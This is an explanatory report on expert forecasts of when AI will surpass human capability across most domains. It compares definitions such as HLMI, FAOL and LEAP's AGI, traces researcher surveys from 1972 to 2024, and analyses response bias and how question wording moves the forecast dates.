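# Will AI surpass human capability across most domains by 2100? What experts forecast and how the forecasts are made

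## What is being forecast, and what a forecast says about 2100

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will match or outperform people across some broad range of work. Researchers have gathered such forecasts since 1972. The forecasts now come from surveys of AI researchers, standing panels of specialists, public forecasting websites, mathematical models of AI progress, and individuals who publish their own odds. From any of these, a reader may want the probability that the event happens by 2100 and the year by which it is 50% likely to have happened.

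Most expert groups think AI will more likely than not surpass human capability across most domains by 2100, but their central dates differ by decades. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. They gave a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098, which makes full automation only slightly more likely than not this century. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in spring 2026 gave an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2100. AGI is a loose name for AI that matches or beats people across most cognitive work. The median superforecaster, a person with a record of measured accuracy in earlier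 forecasting tournaments, also gave 80%. The average forecast on the forecasting website Metaculus in February 2026 gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines* by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

As of December 2026, AI is strong at desk work, while robotics lags. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found that by late 2025 models succeeded more than 70% of the time on text-based work tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model beat human experts on a test of research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that development at the AI company Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because the models themselves were helping, though Anthropic redacted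 the most important evidence (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026).

### What counts as surpassing people

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 using two definitions, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) sets out. One is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore any aspect of a task for which being human is itself an advantage, such as acceptance as a jury member. They are also told to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI could arrive before any employer used it.

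Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The jury exception and the feasibility instruction apply here too. Respondents date HLMI and FAOL more than half a century apart, although the two ought to be nearly the same event, since an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks.

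The HLMI label is older than the AI Impacts definition. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) used it for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". That bar is much lower than the AI Impacts one and includes no condition on cost. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 50% chance by about 2040 to 2050 and 90% by 2075. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the policy research organisation RAND, mixes up the two meanings by attaching Müller and Bostrom's wording to the dates from the AI Impacts survey. It also describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's instructions rule out.

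The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. LEAP's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labor. The system is compared with human performance in 2025, so the standard does not rise if people later get better at their jobs, perhaps with AI's help. The 10% allowance is more generous than it looks, because the remaining tasks could be the hardest part of a job. The event the panelists forecast is more than half of the panel agreeing that AGI exists, which is slightly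 different from AGI existing.

Metaculus has two questions, commonly called the "weak" and "strong" versions, and each depends on a short list of tests that a single system must pass. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* compares the lists. The weak version requires a system to pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human), score 90% on a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT from pictures of the pages, and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. The strong version has a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio files, as well as tests of expert knowledge, programming and robotics. 80,000 Hours argues that the robotics test makes the strong list too strict for anyone who cares about remote work or research. It also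 considers the list too lax because it doesn't test long projects or new scientific insight, so a model could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

"Transformative AI" is defined by its effects rather than by the tasks it can do. The term goes back to the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 used it to mean AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Sarma and colleagues explain that forecasters often turn this into a number, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

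| Definition | All tasks or most | Physical work | Cost | Feasibility or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Every task | Included | Below human workers | Feasibility |
| FAOL (AI Impacts) | Every occupation | Included | Below human workers | Feasibility |
| HLMI (Müller and Bostrom) | Most professions | Included where a profession involves it | No condition | Ability |
| AGI (LEAP) | 90% of tasks in each non-physical occupation | Excluded | Up to five times human labor | On sale, but not necessarily in wide use |
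| Metaculus, weak | Four tests | Excluded | No condition | Publicly known ability |
| Metaculus, strong | Four tests | Robotics test | No condition | Publicly known ability |
| Transformative AI | No list | No condition | No condition | Actual effect on the world |

Suppose a system beats professionals at every desk job but cannot fix a leaking pipe. It would not count as HLMI, which covers every task, or as FAOL, which covers every occupation, including plumber. It would meet LEAP's definition if someone sold it within the cost limit and most of the panel agreed. It would very probably pass the weak Metaculus tests. Whether it passed the strong version would depend on the robotics test, which involves no plumbing. Whether it met Müller and Bostrom's definition would depend on whether desk professions make up "most" professions. It would count as transformative if it sped up research enough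 to multiply economic growth by ten.

Surpassing people "across most domains" is an easier target than HLMI, and achieving HLMI would include achieving it. Anyone who gives HLMI a 70% chance by 2100 should therefore give at least 70% to machines that surpass people in most domains. This makes the survey figures for HLMI a lower bound for the broader question, but the reasoning holds only within one person's beliefs. The AI researchers' date for HLMI, 2042, is earlier than the date LEAP's experts give for AGI, even though LEAP's definition is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work and allows a higher price. The difference must therefore come from who answered or how the organisers asked.

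### Curves, medians and the year 2100

A full forecast is a cumulative curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the event will have happened by then. The curve can only rise or stay flat. The median is the year the curve reaches 50%, the 10th percentile is the year it reaches 10%, and so on. Survey respondents usually give only three points on the curve, each a year and a probability, and analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the results (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

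Here are two invented forecasters with the same median year.

| | By 2035 | By 2050 | By 2075 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 10% | 50% | 90% | 98% |
| Forecaster B | 30% | 50% | 57% | 60% |

Suppose two forecasters, A and B, both give 2050 as their median date for AI surpassing human capability across most domains. A thinks the remaining problems are hard and that steady work will solve them. B thinks present methods will either succeed fairly soon or run into an obstacle that nobody knows how to overcome. A is therefore nearly certain that it will happen by 2100, while B puts the probability not far above 50%. B also thinks it more likely than A does within the next ten years. A's 90th percentile is 2075. B's is somewhere after 2100, and B may not have one at all, because a forecaster who thinks the event might never happen may not give it a 90% probability by any date.

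Published forecasts often don't give a probability for 2100. In early 2025, the community forecast for the strong version of general AI, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), had a median of 2030, 25th and 75th percentiles of 2026 and 2038, and a 1.7% probability of a date after 2199. These figures show only that the probability for 2100 was between 75% and about 98%. *My AI Opinions*, by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Alexander attributes the remaining 25% mainly to the chance of being fundamentally wrong about everything, and gives no end date for it.

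The 2023 AI Impacts forecast for FAOL also had a longer tail than the one for HLMI. Grace and colleagues report a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037, a gap of ten years, but the medians were 2047 and 2116, a gap of 69 years. The 2023 answers therefore put the chance of HLMI by 2100 above 50% and the chance of FAOL by 2100 below it.

### The conditions a forecast carries

Some forecasts answer the question "if this happens, when?" LEAP's dates are of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked for the probability that AGI would exist before 2100, by the panel's own majority verdict, and then for the year, supposing that it did. The median expert answered 80% to the first question. To the second, experts gave 2039 as the 25th percentile, 2050 as the median and 2065 as the 75th percentile. Removing the condition takes one multiplication:

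P(AGI by 2050) = P(AGI by 2100) × P(AGI by 2050, given AGI by 2100) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional curve therefore crosses 50% between 2050 and 2065, probably in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, because the median of the panelists' individual products need not equal the product of the panel's medians. They are still a better guide than the institute's heading, which gives 2050 as the median forecast and omits the condition. For superforecasters, whose conditional median was 2047, the unconditional chance by that year is again about 40%.

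Other forecasts are conditional on the state of the world. Respondents to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) read an instruction before the HLMI question to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A large war or a severe pandemic would presumably count as such a disruption. A forecast without this condition must also account for futures in which a disruption occurs. If someone gives HLMI by 2100 a 90% chance if science continues undisturbed and a 30% chance if it does not, and thinks a major disruption is 10% likely, the unconditional probability is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 84%. This probability is below 90% whenever disruption makes HLMI less likely. A disruption could instead speed AI up, for example through a wartime crash programme to build it, but a setback to science as a whole would more plausibly slow AI down.

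The FAOL question has no such clause, and Grace and colleagues list this among the possible reasons for its later dates. The omission probably explains little, because respondents would have to think a major disruption to science very likely for it to move the median by more than half a century.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects very fast progress in 2027 but adds that timelines lengthen if companies or governments pace or pause the most advanced work. The HLMI wording leaves each respondent to decide whether a legal pause counts as a major negative disruption to science, so two people with identical beliefs about AI and politics could answer differently. Many analyses also depend on a condition that is not in the question. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that current trends in investment and improvement will continue, while granting that a technical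 plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation could each end them.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters often confuse. Capability existence begins when a system with the given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment comes when companies have built the ability into widely used products or workflows. The onset of societal transformation comes when AI measurably changes productivity, labor markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale. HLMI and FAOL belong to the capability stage. LEAP's AGI goes further, since the system must be on sale, and transformative AI belongs to the last stage. Computer scientists typically forecast capability and economists typically forecast transformation, so a researcher who expects AGI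 by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

Estimates of the delay between stages vary a good deal. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, though a user count is a weak measure of how much work has moved from people to AI. Astral Codex Ten gives a 25% chance that less than three years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them, and a 50% chance that less than ten years will.

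How much this delay matters for 2100 depends on when it starts. If HLMI arrives in 2042, even a lag as long as that of factory electrification would end by 2082. If the delay starts in 2098, the survey's date for full automation of labor, three years is enough to push actual use past 2100.

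## Surveys of AI researchers from 1972 to 2024

The survey that produced the 2042 and 2098 dates is the latest in a line of polls dating back to 1972, when Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine intelligence, asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would be before computers showed intelligence at an adult human level. Hardly anyone thought ten years would be enough. The rest split fairly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years, so the middle answer was 50 years, or 2022. Michie didn't ask for probabilities, so the poll gives no odds for 2100.

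### The early polls

Most of the next well-known polls took place at conferences, and the choice of conference greatly affected the results. In 2006 the organisers of AI@50, a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name, asked attendees when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About 41% said it would take more than 50 years, and another 41% said it would never happen. In 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel polled 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their paper, *How long until human-level AI?* (2011), reports a median of 2040 for a 50% chance of AI passing a Turing test, and 2045 for AI doing Nobel-quality science. Some of the difference arises because simulating "every aspect" of intelligence is a harder target, but most people who travel to an AGI conference also already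 believe that AGI can be built. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom got a median of 2050 from 35 people at a 2011 conference on machine intelligence in Oxford.

Müller and Bostrom asked four groups the same question in 2012 and 2013, so their poll shows most clearly how the choice of respondents affects the forecasts. They used the definition of HLMI that is easier to meet, which requires machines to handle only most professions.

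| Group | Invited | Replied | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Attendees of conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Everyone | 549 | 170 | 2040 | 2075 |

The AGI conference attendees made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who replied. Their median date was 2040, the same as the pooled median, while the other three groups had medians between 2048 and 2050. Weighting all four groups equally would also put the overall median in that later range, so the uneven response rates made the headline date eight to ten years earlier. The 90% date also needs care, because about one in six respondents said the probability would never reach 90%.

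Toby Walsh used the same definition of HLMI in early 2017 and got much later dates from researchers. *Expert and Non-expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment* (2018) compares the forecasts of 200 AI researchers, 101 robotics researchers and 548 readers of a news article about AI. The AI researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061, the roboticists by 2065 and the readers by 2039. Walsh's AI researchers did not reach 90% until 2109, which puts their chance by 2100 a little under 90%, while Müller and Bostrom's respondents had put it above 90%. The AI researchers' 50% date was more than a decade later than the one the most cited authors gave in 2012 or 2013, which is surprising given the field's progress in between. Chance could account for some of the gap, since only 29 of the most cited authors replied.

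In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when AI would reach superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Of the 80 fellows who replied, none expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years and 25% never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and described 92.5% of the fellows as placing superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. But "more than 25 years" meant any time after 2041, so it would have included a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2060, which is much the same timeline as researchers gave in other polls.

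Two more polls used a threshold of 90% of tasks. Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee surveyed attendees of three AI conferences in 2018. *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (2020) reports their median forecast of 25 years for a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of the tasks people do for work, and 50 years for 99%. The conference people attended made a statistically significant difference to every forecast. Those at a meeting on human-level AI gave earlier dates and were more confident in them.

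In late 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues wrote to 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two largest machine learning conferences, and 524 took part. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. A year earlier, respondents to a survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues had given about 2043 for a similar threshold. The wording was similar and the surveys were only a year apart, so the different mix of respondents probably explains much of the 17-year gap.

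### How AI Impacts chooses and questions its respondents

AI Impacts avoids the conference problem by finding researchers through their published papers. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people and wrote to all of them.

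The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to reduce the influence of strong opinions about AI risk on who took part. The team first offered $50 to one small pilot group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50 or an equivalent charitable donation. It also sent everyone an announcement beforehand and at least four reminders. About 1,600 of the emails bounced, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people (15%) responded.

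Each respondent answered a randomly assigned subset of the questions, which took a median of about 16 minutes. This let the survey cover many topics without taking an hour of anyone's time. Questions about dates came in two formats, and each person saw only one. Some respondents saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated the number of years until an event reached each one. Others saw three lengths of time and estimated the probability of the event within each. Each person also estimated when AI would be able to do four narrower tasks from a list of 39, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller. In 2023, the question on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) received 1,714 usable answers and the question on full automation of labor (FAOL) received 774.

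In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, reports that on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Even for the most-skipped question, about when AI could do an AI researcher's job, the figure was 90%. Some readers have wrongly inferred from the random assignment that most respondents skipped the important questions.

Before the analysis, the team removed answers that could not be right, mostly because the cumulative probabilities fell in later years. It removed 555 of nearly 18,000 answers for this reason. That is a small share, though it is a little worrying that 206 machine learning researchers made this mistake. The team recorded answers of "never" as 100 million years.

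The questions have hardly changed since 2016, which makes the rounds much easier to compare with each other than with any of the earlier polls. Keeping the wording also preserves old mistakes. One of the time spans in the HLMI question is 40 years, where the other questions have 50, because of a slip in the original. The team tested new questions by having AI researchers and students talk through their thinking as they answered.

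### The four rounds

| Fielded | Whom AI Impacts invited | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 |
| June to August 2022 | A random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 37 |
| October 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | Authors at six venues | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 |

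AI Impacts first published the 2022 survey's 50% date for HLMI as 2059, and Grace and colleagues later gave it as 2060. The difference is probably rounding, since they also describe the 2022 forecast as 37 years away. They report a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029 in the 2022 survey and by 2027 in the 2023 survey, so the 10% date moved much less than the 50% date.

AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio reports that the team sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at the same six venues in 2023, and got 2,052 replies. The team then removed respondents it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The 2023 round had almost 1,200 more respondents, although AI Impacts describes the fourth round on its home page as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

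AI Impacts removed 472 people, or 23% of the replies, which is a large cut. The *FAQ*, which appeared before the 2024 results, criticises a rival survey by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) for apparently excluding 20% of its completed responses. AI Impacts did have a good reason, since the people it removed were outside the intended population. If mistaken invitations were about as common among people who did not reply, the true response rate would still be about 10%.

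#### How much researchers changed their minds

The wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024, a drop of 27 years. Some of that is just the calendar. A researcher who settled on 2061 in 2016 and never thought about it again would have been 45 years away from the date then and 37 years away in 2024. The change in the wait is the change in the median year minus the time that has passed:

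change in wait = (2042 − 2061) − (2024 − 2016) = −19 − 8 = −27

So researchers as a group revised their date by 19 years, and the passage of time accounts for the other eight. Repeating the calculation for each interval, with 2059 as the date from the 2022 round, shows when the revision happened.

| Interval | Fall in the wait | From time passing | From revised views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | 8 years | 6 years | 2 years |
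| 2022 to 2023 | 13 years | 1 year | 12 years |
| 2023 to 2024 | 6 years | 1 year | 5 years |

Researchers' forecast date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 12 years earlier between two surveys about 14 months apart. In that interval, OpenAI released ChatGPT and well-known researchers signed two public letters about the dangers of AI. Grace and colleagues mention both as background, but the survey cannot separate the effect of better models from the effect of widespread discussion of them.

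Little of the drop comes from the change in sample between those rounds, when AI Impacts went from two venues, NeurIPS and ICML, to six. About 58% of the 2023 participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. The drop in the HLMI date was also much too large to attribute to chance (p = 0.0001 among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format).

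The drop is harder to reconcile with the same surveys' findings on individual tasks. Between 2022 and 2023, respondents moved the dates for 32 narrower tasks earlier by only one year on average, and moved 11 of the 32 later. They already expected most of these tasks within ten years, so there was little room for a bigger change. More oddly, respondents in 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in both surveys, yet their date for HLMI was 14 years earlier. Perhaps the arrival of one system that could do many different tasks to some degree made people more confident about HLMI than about individual tasks. It could also be that few respondents work out their HLMI date from the tasks.

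Grace and colleagues have a rough check on the direct answers. They asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI, and how much of the distance from its state when they started to human-level performance the field had covered since. If someone has worked for *t* years and thinks the field has covered a fraction *f* of the distance, then progress at a constant rate would need another

*t* × (1 − *f*) / *f*

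years. Someone with ten years in the field who thinks it has come 40% of the way would get 15 more years. The median result in 2023 was 19 years, or about 2042, compared with 24 years from asking directly. This method leaves out any acceleration, and 60% of respondents said their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it (17% said the first half). Allowing for that would make the date earlier still. On the other hand, 19 years is the median for a single area, and HLMI needs every area to get there, including the slowest. The two errors pull in opposite directions and I see no way to tell from the survey which is larger.

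#### Whether the date just recedes

People often dismiss polls like these because, they say, human-level AI has always been about twenty years away. Sarma and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who found, from limited data on past predictions, that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they write.

The polls of researchers mostly don't fit that pattern. Baum and colleagues' respondents put the Turing test 31 years ahead, Zhang and colleagues' put human-level AI 41 years ahead, and Walsh's AI researchers put it 44 years ahead. The AI Impacts respondents first put HLMI 45 years ahead. If they had kept it at that distance, their 2024 date would have been 2069. The two most recent rounds fall in or near the 15-to-25-year band, and the complaint will be stronger if the next few rounds also give 18 years.

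The record so far suggests a different problem, which is that researchers may be updating too slowly. People who use their evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way they will next change their minds, because if they could, they should already have changed them. If anything, each year without HLMI should push the median slightly later, but all three revisions moved it earlier. Three revisions by three different sets of people are thin evidence, and AI did surprise nearly everyone in 2023. But if researchers are updating too slowly, 2042 is still too late.

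### Who answers and who doesn't

Grace (2024) summarised the 2023 results online in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. One reader replied that a 15% response rate made the results hard to trust, because they suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had been less likely to open the survey and would have answered differently. The comment was about the risk questions, but the same worry applies to dates, since someone who thinks HLMI is centuries off may see little point in a survey about it.

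The response rate is not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, and that researchers should expect about 10% when they send more than 20,000 invitations. O'Donovan and colleagues got 4% from AI researchers. But a normal response rate can still leave plenty of room for bias, and the rate in the AI Impacts series has halved since 2016.

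The best evidence on the size of the bias comes from the 2023 round. The team took random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't, and compared what it could find about them in public sources.

- People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
- Women were 66% as common, though they made up only about a tenth of either group.
- Researchers with 1,000 or more citations responded at 69% of the base rate, meaning the rate for the whole group.
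- People in Asia responded at 84% of the base rate.

These are real differences, especially the first, but they affect the HLMI date only if the missing people would have given different answers. The team found no statistically significant link between the date and most of these traits, though Asia was an exception.

Matching on demographics can't show whether people declined to take part because of their opinions, and the evidence on that is more indirect. About 15% of people who opened the 2023 survey left without answering anything, and they could see at most three pages of questions before having to answer one. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. If many researchers found the subject silly, more would presumably have quit partway through.

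AI Impacts also mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents might have stayed away because of their views, and doubts that the figure is really so high. It is worth seeing what it would do. With 85% of the invited researchers not responding, 10% of them is 8.5% of the whole population. Suppose every one of those people gives HLMI no chance at all by 2047, and that the other non-respondents think like the respondents. The average probability for 2047 would then be

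0.915 × 50% + 0.085 × 0% ≈ 46%

The median year would be some years later, when the respondents' curve reaches about 55%. Even a boycott by committed sceptics on that scale would therefore leave the date well inside this century. Only a much larger boycott would undo the result, and it would have to have barely shown up in the dropout figures.

The sample could also include too many enthusiasts. AI Impacts has links to the community that works on the risks of advanced AI, and Grace thinks members of that community probably respond more often. Only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of machines smarter than people, which roughly limits that community's share of the sample. 7.6% had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive.

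That last figure is reassuring about bias, but less so about the quality of the forecasts. More than nine in ten of the respondents who gave a date for HLMI had not taken a special interest in the question, and they answered it as part of a survey that took about 15 minutes. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research but have no special skill at forecasting.

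Sarma and colleagues note that surveys of AI researchers may include too many optimists, because people who are optimistic about the field are more likely to enter it. Following up with non-respondents would not fix this bias, which would tend to make the forecast dates too early. However, sixteen years ago one could have raised the same concern about people who chose to work on neural networks, and they would have been right to be optimistic.

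### Region and career stage

In each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, researchers who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who did it in North America. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), the paper on the 2016 round, gives forecasts of 30 years away for the Asian group and 74 for the North American one. In 2023 the Asian group's date was 11 years earlier than that of everyone else combined. Because the comparison group is different, these figures don't show how far the gap has closed. Nobody has a well-tested explanation for the gap.

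Because the Asian group also responded less, the published date should be slightly too late. The correction is small. In 2023 the group supplied 624 of the 1,609 HLMI answers with a known region, or 39%. If its members had responded at the base rate instead of at 84% of it, they would have supplied about 46%. Moving seven percentage points of the sample to a date 11 years earlier shifts the average by about 0.8 years. (Averaging dates in this way is only approximate, since the published figure comes from averaging curves.)

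Career stage made no significant difference to HLMI forecasts in the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues divided respondents into four groups by time in the field, and then again by number of citations, and found no clear pattern in the dates either way. But these comparisons included only respondents whose details the team had looked up, in groups of 36 to 65 people. Opinions on HLMI vary so widely that a gap of several years between junior and senior researchers could easily go unnoticed in samples of that size. The result does rule out a strong tendency for newcomers to give earlier dates than veterans, since that should have shown up even in groups this small.

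### Researchers at the frontier companies

A more serious complaint is that the survey misses the people who know most. According to Portfolio, the survey's team thinks researchers at the companies building the most advanced models are probably under-represented in the 2024 round, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. Someone who has spent three years training models at such a company without publishing a paper is not on the list. Those on the list may also be less likely to answer, judging by the low response from industry in 2023.

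Adding these people in proportion to their numbers would change very little. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are 2,000 of them beside the 20,000 researchers on the list, and that they give HLMI an 80% chance by 2042 where the others give it 50%. The combined figure for 2042 is then

(20,000 × 50% + 2,000 × 80%) / 22,000 ≈ 53%

This would move the median earlier by perhaps a year or two, so the survey is a reasonably good measure of what published AI researchers think. The complaint is a strong one only if each frontier researcher's view should count for much more than anyone else's.

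There is a decent case that staff at frontier AI labs forecast better than other researchers. They see models months before the public does, know what the next training runs will cost, and can watch how much of their own work the models have taken over. An academic who studies the theory of optimisation, for example, may know little more about any of this than an attentive reader of the news. However, frontier staff chose their employers partly because they expected the work to succeed, and they work with colleagues who agree with them. Many also hold shares whose value depends on other people expecting the same success. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) also includes every kind of physical work, where someone training language models has no obvious advantage over a roboticist.

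I would give people who have seen unreleased models extra weight on what AI will be able to do in the next two or three years, but not much extra on whether a machine will be able to wire a house more cheaply than an electrician by 2060. The survey's forecasts for the nearest years are therefore its least reliable. The 10% date of 2027 in the 2023 round came mostly from people who had not seen unreleased models.

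### The age of the answers

By September 2026, the most recent answers in the series, which put the date at 2042, were 21 months old. The forecast moved slowly between 2016 and 2022, but the last two rounds brought the date forward by 12 years and then by five, each after little more than a year. The date has probably moved again since, most likely to earlier than 2042, although nobody can say by how much until AI Impacts publishes another round. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel in spring 2026, but it asked a different group of people about a different definition.

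The publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers in the first nine days of October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. About 22% said that AGI already exists, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. Only 4% thought it impossible. The median respondent therefore expected AGI between about 2029 and 2031, more than a decade before the AI Impacts date for HLMI.

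Very little of that difference can be attributed to a change of opinion since 2024. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. This definition excludes physical work, sets no limit on cost and covers only a wide range of tasks, whereas HLMI covers all of them. The poll also included people who had contributed only to preprints, and with 103 respondents, each percentage has a margin of error of up to about ten points, even if the sample was random.

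The answers are also not very consistent. About 52% of respondents said that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, yet 66% said it already exists or will within five years, so at least 18% must have said both. Some of them may think the breakthrough is close. Those who believe AGI already exists can consistently hold both views only if they think the breakthrough has happened.

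## How the wording of the question moves the date

In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task by 2042 and every occupation by 2098. AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of the two questions, so the two groups should have had similar beliefs. But their dates were 56 years apart, about three times the shift in the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) since 2016.

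### The forecasts for every occupation

| Round | 50% chance of every task (HLMI) | 50% chance of every occupation (FAOL) | Gap in years | FAOL wait ÷ HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 | 3.8 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

The 2016 survey's date for full automation of labor (FAOL) comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which put it 122 years away. The paper on the 2023 round gives 2136 for the same survey, a difference too small to matter here. The gap between the dates for every task and every occupation has narrowed in years since 2022, but the ratio between the two waits has grown since 2016. Researchers in 2016 expected to wait less than three times as long for every occupation as for every task, and by 2024 they expected to wait four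 times as long.

The FAOL date has also varied much more than the HLMI date. It became 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 14 months, then another 18 years earlier. The 48-year drop was statistically significant (p = 0.0052 among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format), but the forecast curve is so flat that a change of a few percentage points can move the median year by decades. When Adamczewski recalculated the 2023 forecast with the original method, he got a 20% chance of FAOL by 2051, 50% by 2110 and 80% by 2843.

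The probability of FAOL by 2100 barely changed between 2023 and 2024, although the median date moved 18 years. It was roughly 45% to 50% in 2023, based on Adamczewski's figures, and just above 50% in 2024, when the median was 2098. Adamczewski's recalculation gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and an 80% chance by 2110, which implies between 75% and 80% by 2100. Asking about occupations instead of tasks therefore lowered the probability for 2100 by about 30 percentage points.

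Researchers are split on whether FAOL will arrive by 2100, and few put the probability near 50%. Adamczewski looked at the probability each person's fitted curve gave for 2080 and 2100, and found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. The average falls in the middle because the two clusters are of similar size. He found no such split over HLMI.

### Why the two dates ought to be close

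HLMI requires machines to do "every task". FAOL requires that, for any occupation, people could build machines "to carry out the task" better and more cheaply than human workers. The FAOL wording thus treats an occupation as a task. If an occupation is a task, HLMI implies FAOL and cannot come before it. HLMI should even come somewhat later, since people do many tasks that are not part of any occupation.

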